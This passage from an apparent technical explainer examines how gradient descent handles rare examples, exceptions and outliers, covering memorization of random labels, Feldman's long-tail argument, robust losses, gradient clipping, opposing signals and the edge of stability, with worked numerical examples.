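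That is roughly what happened. With 16 to 128 rules, the transformers moved toward the general method and then away from it as they memorized the list. With 362 or more, they learned the general method and kept it. Estimates of λ for the memorizing models rose with the length of the list, and passed the value for the general method at about the length where the transformers first moved toward that method before memorizing.

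The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference. For any finite list, memorization has a slightly lower loss than the general method, so Bayesian inference would favor it given enough data. But the transformers trained on long lists showed no sign of switching to memorization. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked capacity, trained for too short a time or lost some of their ability to change, or whether SGD really differs from Bayesian inference.

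Some theory also supports a connection between SGD and Bayesian inference. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as a slow diffusion, like a fluid moving through porous rock. If the process settles into a steady state, the chance of finding SGD at a given solution is a modified version of the Bayesian probability, with more weight on solutions that SGD can easily reach. The derivation assumes large batches and suitable learning rates. Large language models usually stop training well before reaching a steady state, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to them.

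Counterexamples exist even with two parameters. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes simulations in which a whole line of settings has the lowest possible loss and one point on the line has the smallest λ. As the data grow, Bayesian probability concentrates at that point. In one version, the loss curved upward away from the line. Noise from random batches kept pushing SGD off the line, and the slope there carried it toward that point, as the theory predicts. In another, the loss was almost flat in every direction near the line. The noise faded along with the slope, and SGD stayed wherever it first came close to the line.

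Those simulations are far simpler than a neural network, and they show that SGD and Bayesian inference can disagree but not how often they do. Until we know how often, the figure of 345 exceptions only illustrates how the drawbacks of fitting a few points can outweigh the benefits. We can't use it to predict what SGD will do with a particular dataset.

### When gradient descent itself stops short

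Gradient descent can also leave points unfitted when there is no weight decay and the network has plenty of capacity. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative. The targets follow a linear rule plus random noise, and the loss is half the squared error.

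If the starting weights are small, the steps are tiny and there are enough examples, training almost always leads the network to a nearly linear function, made of the ordinary least-squares fits to two halves of the data. This function captures the rule and leaves the noise unfitted. The same happens at any width, even when the network is wide enough to pass exactly through every noisy target. Training for longer doesn't change the result, even without a time limit.

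This happens because neurons line up along a few directions early in training, as Tsoy and Konstantinov also found. Neurons that respond to the same examples then get nearly the same updates, so they keep pointing the same way. In the setting of the proof, a network with a thousand neurons ends up computing what two could. Two neurons can't fit thousands of noisy points exactly. Once they reach their best fit, the gradients from the different points cancel, and no small step leads toward the weights that would give a lower loss.

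Having more examples makes a complete fit less likely. The number needed for the proof grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of input values, so doubling the number of input values requires a little over eight times as many examples. With that much data, the average pull of the examples at the start of training is close to what it would be with infinite data, and it favors only a few directions.

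Boursier and Flammarion regard this as a benefit, and for their data it is, because the unfitted part of each target is pure noise. A network that ignored the noise would predict new data better than one that fitted every point. But an isolated exception would pull on the neurons in the same way as a noisy target, and a network that had settled into two directions would have no spare neurons to fit it.

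The proof needs restrictive conditions. For example, the inputs must be symmetric around zero, and none may lie close to the boundary between the two halves of the data. The paper conjectures similar behavior whenever a small network could have produced the targets, but does not prove it. The outcome can also be quite different when examples are scarce. If there are no more examples than values in each input, the neurons may line up along very many directions, which gives the network much more freedom to fit each point separately.

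## When networks memorize rare examples after all

Rarity, interference and limited capacity do not always prevent a network from fitting odd examples. Many image classifiers learn to give the assigned label for nearly all of their training photographs, including those that are mislabeled or look nothing like the rest of their class. A network with spare capacity, trained on the same examples many times, will usually fit the odd ones too, and fitting even one can improve its predictions on new cases of the same kind.

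### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known demonstration that networks can memorize their training examples. The researchers replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Nothing in a picture then predicted its label, so each example was like an exception that follows no rule. A small version of Inception, a standard image network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set but scored about 86% on test images.

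On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted any settings for the task. It still fitted about 90% with the usual measures against overfitting. In one case, however, weight decay did prevent memorization. AlexNet, an older design, fitted 99.8% of the random CIFAR-10 labels without weight decay but failed to fit them with it.

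The small Inception network had enough capacity to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10. Storing a label chosen at random from ten takes 3.3 bits, so storing all 50,000 labels takes about 166,000 bits. The network had 1.65 million parameters, so it needed to store only a tenth of a bit in each. Language models have stored 2 bits per parameter when trained on biographies.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d input values each. The network first uses d parameters to reduce each input to a single number, a weighted sum chosen so that no two examples get the same number. With the examples sorted by that number, each of n neurons switches on just before a different example. Its output weight can then be set to fit that example without changing the output on earlier ones. The n switching points and n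 output weights are the other 2n parameters. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, and the experiments show that SGD can find parameters that fit arbitrary labels.

On random labels, SGD's loss hardly moved for the first few passes, then fell quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Images of random noise were faster to fit than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. If so, it is the same effect that lets gradient descent learn rare classes quickly when inputs are nearly orthogonal.

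### Patterns first, then noise

Networks that can memorize all their training examples still learn the common patterns first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues assigned random labels to between 20% and 80% of the examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, 2017). Accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network began to fit the random labels. Rahaman and colleagues saw the same order in their experiments with rapidly varying noise.

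Arpit and colleagues also trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. On real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, so some were much easier to learn than others. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, how often the network got each example right varied about as much as it would by chance. Enlarging the training set also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, because each new noise example has to be memorized, while a new real example often repeats a pattern the network has already learned.

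A network can also forget an example it has learned. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each training example whenever it came up in a batch and counted how often the network got it wrong after getting it right the time before. In five runs on MNIST, 91.7% of the examples were never forgotten once learned, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The number of times each example was forgotten had a correlation of 0.89 between runs, so forgetting depended mostly on the example rather than on chance.

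The CIFAR-10 images that the network forgot most often had unusual features or ambiguous content. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the images random labels, the network forgot those images most often, and every one of them at least once, because updates for other examples kept overwriting what it had learned about them.

The researchers took 5,000 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained on each group in turn for 20 epochs. Training on the forgettable images barely reduced accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images greatly reduced accuracy on the forgettable ones. This is probably because an odd picture of a truck still shows much of what trucks have in common, while an ordinary picture has none of the odd one's peculiarities.

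### Many passes or one

Despite this forgetting, training error can reach nearly zero because the examples the model still gets wrong make up a growing share of the gradient. Suppose a training set has 990 ordinary examples and one exception, and the loss is cross-entropy. Once the model gives each ordinary example a probability of 0.999, the slope on each is 0.001 in size, for a total of 0.99. If the exception has a probability of 0.01, its slope is also 0.99, so it pulls as hard as all the ordinary examples combined, even if they all pull the other way. Each further epoch repeats that pull, and training only has to find a change that fixes the exception without undoing the rest.

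A network usually needs more than one epoch to memorize rare examples. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that simple networks trained on wrong labels had memorized almost none of them after one epoch. When all labels were random, or when the wrong labels came from swapping particular pairs of classes, memorization took roughly 7 to 14 epochs to reach its 10% mark.

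Large language models see most of their training text only once. A sentence that occurs once therefore contributes to one update, and hundreds of thousands of other updates can then overwrite its effect. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, cites a finding that methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, barely beat guessing. This was partly because the models had made nearly a single pass through a huge dataset.

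Networks can memorize rare examples when training repeats them enough, and larger models need fewer repetitions. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training language models on a set of documents. After six passes, models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters could reproduce fewer than 1% of the documents exactly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could reproduce 47%, and a Llama 3.1 model of the same size could reproduce 67%.

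Language models do seem to memorize some text that appears only a few times in their training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages whose second 32 tokens a Pythia model could reproduce from the first 32. They simulated updates at saved stages of training and measured whether each would improve or worsen the model's predictions on these passages. For memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data, updates from other text worsened the predictions throughout most of training, so the model needed the repeats to undo this. For those with five copies or fewer, updates from other text had almost no effect on average. In neural tangent kernel terms, K was close to zero between these rare passages and the rest of the data, so other text didn't overwrite them.

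That explanation fits the theory well, but the passages may be less rare than they look. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) points to evidence that most text apparently memorized from a few copies has near-copies elsewhere in the data or follows a common template, and that random strings must appear at least a few dozen times to be memorized. Near-copies could also explain the harmless updates that Eichin and colleagues found, because training on similar text would strengthen the model's memory of a passage while training on unrelated text weakened it.

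Image generators allow a cleaner test because researchers can add pictures of their choosing. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added images of increasing strangeness to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. By an internal measure of memorization, the model needed fewer copies to memorize stranger images, and only one copy of the strangest. But the training set had to contain about eight copies of an image, however strange it was, before the image turned up among 100,000 generated pictures. So an isolated example seen once per epoch can leave a lasting trace in a model that doesn't reproduce it.

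### A definition of memorization

A correct answer on a training example does not show that the model memorized it, because the model might have got it right anyway. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, therefore defines memorization by a comparison:

memorization of example i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

"Correct" means matching the recorded label, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Some made-up figures for the past-tense model show how the score behaves:

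| Training pair | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk–walked | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| abseil–abseiled | 99% | 92% | 0.07 |
| slay–slew | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| stay–stew (an error) | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |

The rare valid case scores low because the "-ed" rule already covers it. The exception and the error both score high, so the score cannot separate them.

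The average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. An image network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the average is about 0.9.

Researchers use a similar definition of memorization for language models. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, the definition compares accuracy on a passage between models trained with it and models trained without it. This definition is stricter than asking whether a model can reproduce a passage, since a model could continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without having seen the page it was taken from.

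### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that for many real datasets, a learner has to memorize the labels of some rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data. In classical advice, memorization is a fault, on the grounds that the label of one freak example gives a learner no information about the others.

The argument starts from the variety within a class. "Bird" covers many species, photographed from many angles and in many settings, and each combination is a subpopulation. A few are common, but most are rare. If their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, the rare ones together make up a sizable share of the inputs a model will receive.

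Feldman then assumes that a learner cannot reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it, and that labeling that one example correctly improves its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. The second assumption is plausible for methods that judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks too.

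Suppose that exactly one of the n training examples comes from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, learning it lowers the error rate on new data by about 1/n. But the example might instead be an outlier that will almost never recur, or an ordinary case with the wrong label. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner can fit the useful lone examples only by fitting the useless ones too.

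For correctly labeled data, the theorem gives the cost:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of lone examples left unfitted)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. If α stands for a subpopulation's frequency,

τ = average of α² × (1 − α)^(n − 1) / average of α × (1 − α)^(n − 1)

The denominator is proportional to the chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once, and the extra α in the numerator weights that chance by how often the subpopulation will come up again.

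For example, suppose 50,000 training examples are drawn from common cases and two kinds of rare subpopulation: 10,000 unusual ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and 100,000 freakish ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 5 million. About 3,680 of the unusual subpopulations and 990 of the freakish ones will appear exactly once. Fitting the 3,680 unusual examples lowers the error rate by 7.4 percentage points, and fitting the 990 freakish ones lowers it by only 0.02. But the learner can't tell which kind each of these 4,670 lone examples is, so it can be sure of the 7.4 points only by fitting them all.

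Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and leaving one of these unfitted raises the expected error by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

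Wrong labels reduce the benefit of fitting a lone example but do not remove it. If the recorded label is still the most likely one by a margin κ, the extra error from leaving the example unfitted is multiplied by κ. With two possible labels, one that is 90% likely to be right has a margin of 0.8. This does not apply to a mislabeled example with many correctly labeled neighbors. If the data give the past tense of "stay" as "stayed" a hundred times and "stew" once, a learner can infer the right answer from the other hundred examples, and fitting the error may do harm.

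Leaving rare examples unmemorized also doesn't reduce accuracy when no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, for instance because the dataset is large enough to include each one many times. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), co-authored by Feldman, shows how accurate learning requires less memorization as the number of examples grows.

The theorem establishes what an accurate learner must do, but not how gradient descent comes to do it. Feldman's later work with Chiyuan Zhang suggests an indirect cause. In their account, developers choose network designs and training lengths that are accurate on benchmarks with long tails and few errors in the data, and this selects procedures that memorize. The theorem also assumes that fitting a lone example doesn't reduce accuracy on others, which is false when the network has too little capacity.

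### Testing the argument on images

Measuring memorization directly would mean removing one example, retraining many times, and repeating this for every other example, which would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used far fewer. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. Any given image was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could compare the two groups for every image using the same 2,000 networks.

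About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Images with high scores were a mixture of unusual but valid cases, ambiguous pictures and labeling errors, as the theory predicts. Removing the 32% from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images were removed at random. As a group, the memorized images therefore helped test accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, even with the labeling errors included, but only by about 0.8 points.

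The more specific prediction is that a memorized image should help the networks classify particular new images correctly. Using the same networks, Feldman and Zhang measured how much each training image raised the chance of a correct answer on each test image. They counted same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised that chance by at least 0.15.

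| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, which is when memorization matters according to the theory. MNIST has thousands of fairly uniform examples of each digit, and almost none of its test images depended on a memorized training image.

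When the researchers removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall. So memorizing these training images helped almost only the few test images that resembled them.

Some of that benefit comes from flaws in the benchmarks. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from one set of photographs taken together. Fewer than 20% of the pairs showed an effect that large. In most of the others, the two images looked very similar but did not come from the same set.

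A second limitation is that removing an image also removes everything the network would learn from it, including patterns it shares with other images. A network might get most of that benefit by training on the image without memorizing it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra random label, trained a separate output layer to predict it, and penalized the rest of the network when that layer succeeded. Without the penalty, the extra layer could predict about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet, so the network had kept enough detail to recognize most of its training images individually.

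With the penalty, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a small penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of many of its subpopulations and hurts otherwise. They used a different kind of network on each dataset, so the data alone may not explain the difference. Still, the ImageNet result shows that a standard network can memorize enough to reduce its accuracy.

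Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, sharply slowed the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. This also seems to count against Feldman, because it suggests that memorization is unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on held-out images. By the definition above, they were memorizing a large share of their examples even with dropout.

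### Telling rare cases from errors

In practice, the weakest premise is that a useful lone example looks just like a mistake. This is exactly true in Feldman's mathematical model, where examples have no features that a learner could compare. Real examples do have such features, and some errors affect training in a distinctive way. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) used a version of CIFAR-10 with human labeling mistakes and measured how much each example added to the number of independent directions in which the examples pull the network. Mislabeled images made up 39.7% of the images tested but 94.4% of the 100 that added most.

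A mislabeled cat in CIFAR-10, though, has thousands of correctly labeled cats around it, and Feldman's theory already implies that a learner can spot the error in that case. It is harder to tell a mislabeled image from a valid image with no close neighbors. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier work in which unusual valid examples and noisy ones behaved differently during training, so it seems possible to separate them to some extent too.

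Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize the long-tail literature for treating rare classes, unusual members of common classes and errors as one phenomenon. Methods that suppress all memorization discard valid rare cases along with the errors. If training can separate the two even roughly, a learner could be nearly as accurate as Feldman's best learner while memorizing fewer errors.

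### When a memorized case helps with new ones

Memorizing an example helps a network with new cases only if more of its kind turn up and the network treats them like the one it memorized. The second condition failed in the slab experiment by Shah and colleagues, where what the networks memorized did not carry over to new points of the same kind.

With a suitable network, though, a memorized case can help even with new cases that don't closely resemble it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies how a model can combine rare features it has seen only separately. Suppose a linear model adds up a weight for each feature present, and common features A and B have weights of 2 and 3. One training example contains A, B and a rare feature R, with a target of 9. Fitting it exactly requires a weight of 4 for R. Another example contains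 A and a different rare feature, S, with a target of 3, so S must have a weight of 1. The model can then correctly predict 5 for an input with both R and S, although it has seen each only once and never together.

This works because each example contains only one unfamiliar feature, so the common features account for the rest of the target. Zhou and colleagues prove that if feature frequencies fall quickly enough, most examples with a rare feature have this form. If the targets contain random noise, the weight learned for a rare feature includes the noise from its example, and these errors add up when a new case combines several such features.

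They also tested the idea on neural networks. Each input was three small images, mostly MNIST digits, and the networks had to predict the sum of their values. Ten characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9, appeared once each in the training data. Each test input contained two of those ten images. Three networks processed each image separately and then combined the results in different ways, while a fourth mixed the images starting in its first layer.

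| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, simple sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks memorized their training examples, but only those that processed the images separately could use what they had memorized in new combinations. Strong decay raised the training loss of the simple-sum network only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but it made the test loss 16 times as high. As with the rare tokens under weight decay, a small change in the average hid much worse performance on the rare part. The test used the same ten drawings as the training set, so it shows that the networks could recombine memorized images, but not whether they would recognize a new drawing of the same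 character.

Weaker evidence suggests a similar benefit in language models. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to reasoning problems and counted how often each solution method appeared. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often and solved more new problems with them. Larger sets also contain more of everything else, so the rare methods may not account for all of the improvement.

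Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can do harm if a rare feature has a wrong label or only happens to occur alongside something else. Even then, the model may keep the general method it has learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had learned a reasoning task and then memorized wrong answers mixed into their training data. When the researchers reset the activity of certain neurons to what it had been before the models memorized the errors, the models largely stopped giving the wrong answers, and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%. The models had fitted the errors by making small adjustments on top of the general method.

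## When a few outliers have a large effect

The language models that memorized wrong answers kept their general method, so those errors had little effect on their answers to new problems. Other outliers can change a model's output on every input. Suppose someone mistypes one of the toy problem's thousand targets as 1,000 instead of 1. The average target rises from 0.01 to about 1.01, and the constant c settles there, above every correct target.

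A rare example has little weight in the average loss, but its pull on a parameter is that weight times the size of its gradient, so a large enough gradient can make up for the example's rarity. The gradient's size depends on the loss function, how strongly the output responds to the parameter, and how far the output is from the target.

### How the choice of loss limits an outlier's pull

When the loss is half the squared error, its slope is output − target, whose size has no upper limit. At c = 1.009, the 990 ordinary examples and the nine remaining exceptions together pull c downward with a strength of 998.991, which balances the upward pull of the single mistyped example.

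Absolute error, |output − target|, has a slope of 1 or −1 however far the output is from the target. For any c between 0 and 1, 990 examples push c down and 10 push it up, each with equal strength, so c falls to 0, the median target. The typing error makes no difference, because a target of 1,000 pushes no harder than a target of 1. But the ten true exceptions also lose the small effect they had under squared error, and exceptions cannot move c until they make up half of the data.

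The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is a compromise between squared and absolute error. It equals half the squared error up to a chosen distance from the target and continues as a straight line beyond it, so its slope never exceeds that distance.

| Loss | c with correct targets | c with one target of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.010 | 1.009 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
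| Huber, threshold 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 works well here because no correct target is more than 1 away from c. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps the typing error from having a large effect, but it removes nine-tenths of the exceptions' effect. With real data, nobody knows in advance which threshold separates the exceptions from the errors.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, limits the pull in another way. Its slope with respect to the recorded answer's score is p − 1, where p is that answer's predicted probability, so the slope's size never exceeds 1, although the loss has no upper limit. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of 610 on one prediction by a language model that had become unstable. The slope was still only about −1. An answer with a predicted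 probability of 0.01 has a loss of only 4.6, but its slope is −0.99, so its pull is almost as strong.

In classification, then, no mistake is equivalent to typing 1,000 instead of 1. But the limit applies only to the slope at the output, and the pull on a parameter also depends on how much the output changes when that parameter moves. In a linear classifier, the slope for a weight is the slope at the output times the input value, so an input value of 100 pulls a hundred times as hard as an input value of 1. Absolute error and the Huber loss also limit only the slope at the output, so an example with an extreme input can still dominate training.

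Absolute error behaves differently in a classifier, where it is proportional to 1 − p, with p being the probability the model gives to the labeled class. With two classes, its slope with respect to the score is proportional to p × (1 − p). When p is 0.01, this is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so examples that the model gets badly wrong have almost no effect on training. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) notes that absolute error tolerates wrong labels but is less effective for training classifiers. A likely reason is that a hard example the model has yet to learn gets the same small slope as a mislabeled one.

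### What gradient clipping does

Gradient clipping, used in training the Olmo 3 models, directly limits an outlier's effect by capping the length of the batch's gradient. It doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it reduces the effect of the ordinary examples in the batch by the same proportion as the outlier's.

Suppose c is at 0.01 in the toy problem and a batch of ten contains the mistyped target. The batch gradient is about −100, so with a learning rate of 0.1, c would jump by 10. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 reduces the jump to 0.1. The typing error appears in 1% of batches, and over many updates c hovers around 0.019 instead of 1.009. This is still nearly twice the correct value, because the error can contribute up to 1 to the clipped batch gradient, about ten times what a true exception contributes.

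Clipping no longer protects the fit if each update uses the full dataset. The full gradient at c = 0.01 is only −0.999, because averaging divides the error's slope by a thousand, so clipping at 1 never takes effect and c still ends at 1.009.

Clipping each example's gradient separately, before averaging, avoids this problem. Private training methods clip this way and add random noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. In the toy problem, the clipping alone has the same effect as the Huber loss, including the drawback of a low threshold.

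*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows how a training procedure can end up with such a threshold. Its toy dataset is 60% zeros and 40% ones, so the mean is 0.4. An existing method adjusts the threshold to match the size of the typical gradient. Once the estimate of the mean moves toward 0, the majority's gradients shrink and the method lowers the threshold, which weakens the minority's pull. The estimate then moves closer to 0, and the cycle repeats until it reaches 0. On two image datasets, setting a minimum threshold raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports that a low threshold reduces the influence of hard classes much more than that of easy ones.

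Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping gives no general protection against mislabeled examples. For a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping amounts to replacing the loss with a Huber-like one. The pull of a mislabeled example stops growing at the threshold but never shrinks, however far the example is on the wrong side of the boundary. They show that on some datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, random label errors make the best classifier under the clipped loss no better than guessing.

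Menon and colleagues propose clipping only the part of the gradient that comes from the logarithm in cross-entropy. With a threshold of 10, if the model assigns an example's recorded label a probability of 0.01, the slope is about 0.1 instead of 0.99, and it approaches zero as the probability does. This limits the damage from random label errors, but it would reduce the effect of a correctly labeled exception just as much.

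Their negative result concerns the worst case, and ordinary clipping can still help. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tested it in zeroth-order training, which estimates gradients by changing the parameters and measuring the loss, without backpropagation. Clipping improved test accuracy when fewer than about half of the labels were wrong. In that range, it clipped the gradients of mislabeled examples much more often than those of correctly labeled ones, because the estimated gradients of mislabeled examples were larger.

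Bad data can also arrive in long runs. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) inserted four stretches of random images and labels into training on CIFAR-10. The first two cut test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The paper's optimizer, which revises its own rules during training, tried clipping and then added a rule that holds back any batch with a much higher loss than recent clean ones. Such a rule could also hold back a batch full of unusual but valid cases.

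### Opposing signals

Some outliers have large gradients even though their labels are correct. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that such outliers often come in paired groups that share a strong feature but need opposite outputs. They called these "opposing signals".

The researchers trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image. At various points they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen most. In one pair of groups, the first contained planes against blue sky and the second contained other things against blue sky. Strengthening the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. Other pairs included cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights.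 In text, one group had the word "the" after a colon, and the opposing group had a new line after a colon.

The loss on one group rose while the loss on its opposite fell, and at the next update the reverse happened. The swings grew over many updates until they caused a spike in the overall loss.

A small calculation shows why the early swings barely change the average loss. Suppose a weight w multiplies a sky feature of size 30, and the target is 1 for planes and −1 for other things. The two groups are equally common and together make up 0.1% of the data. At w = 0 their gradients cancel, and each group has a loss of 0.5. If w moves to 0.02, the output on both groups becomes 0.6. The loss falls to 0.08 on planes and rises to 1.28 on the others, but the average loss over all the data rises by only 0.00018.

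Whether the swings grow depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as a parameter moves. In this example the slope of the average loss is 0.001 × 30² × w, so the curvature is 0.9. A feature of size 1 present in every image would have a curvature of 1, so the sky feature's size almost makes up for its rarity.

Each update multiplies w by 1 − learning rate × curvature. With a learning rate of 1 and a curvature of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.1, so w shrinks quickly. But if training strengthens the sky feature from 30 to 50, the curvature rises to 2.5 and the multiplier becomes −1.5. Then w changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at every update, so the high loss alternates between the two groups.

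Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that training strengthens the sky feature, despite the trouble it causes, because using it is the quickest way to reduce the loss before the network has learned to tell a plane from a bird. When they gave a network a plain sky-colored image, its internal response to the color grew rapidly early in training. The predicted class then began to swing back and forth, and the response slowly declined. In a similar network trained with a very small learning rate, which prevented the swings, the response kept growing. The swings may therefore help a network rely less on a crude cue.

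Opposing signals also affect ordinary SGD, though the swings are less regular because a batch may contain more of one group than the other. The researchers built a variant of SGD that takes a fixed-size step for any parameter whose gradient exceeds a threshold and gives less weight to the latest batch. It matched Adam on two image networks, although only 10% to 25% of the parameters exceeded the threshold at each update.

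The evidence has some gaps. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye and gave no formal definition of an opposing signal. Their proof is for a two-layer linear network and covers the rise in curvature but not the swings that follow. They call their understanding of the mechanism "incomplete".

If a few examples account for most of a spike, a developer might try leaving them out. Chen and colleagues tried this with a 162-million-parameter language model, at learning rates high enough to cause spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well overall. Skipping the batches that seemed to set off a spike only delayed the next one.

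A small change to the text could also remove most of an example's loss. For the prediction with a loss of 610, the model had to complete "Commandery" after "Command". Replacing "Command" with a comma, with the same target, cut the loss to 12.7. An outlier can account for most of a spike, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the cause lies at least partly in the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. Adding adjustable scale factors to the network's normalization layers greatly reduced the spikes without changing the data.

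### The edge of stability

Gradient descent on a loss with curvature a is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/a. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 is stable only if the curvature is below 200. The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction in which its parameters move, and researchers call the highest curvature the sharpness.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in full-batch training, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays close to that value. They named this condition the edge of stability. The loss rises on some updates but still falls over longer periods.

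Training usually doesn't diverge when sharpness rises further, even though the simple formula implies it should. The formula assumes constant curvature, which a real network doesn't have. As the swings grow, they push the parameters toward a region with lower curvature. The swings then shrink, and the sharpness can rise again. Alex Damian and colleagues, who worked out this cycle, call it self-stabilization.

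Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same condition in language models of up to 787 million parameters, trained with AdamW. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the real loss with a simple approximation based on its current slope and curvature, and tested which learning rates made training on it diverge. In many cases the actual learning rate was close to the lowest rate that did. The models moved away from the edge of stability when the learning rate fell far enough, and did not stay at the edge when batches were small.

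Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals cause the edge of stability, because the swings in their outlier groups coincided with it. Whether they do is still an open question. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains the rise in sharpness without referring to particular examples, by comparing the sharpness at the start of training with the level where it would settle.

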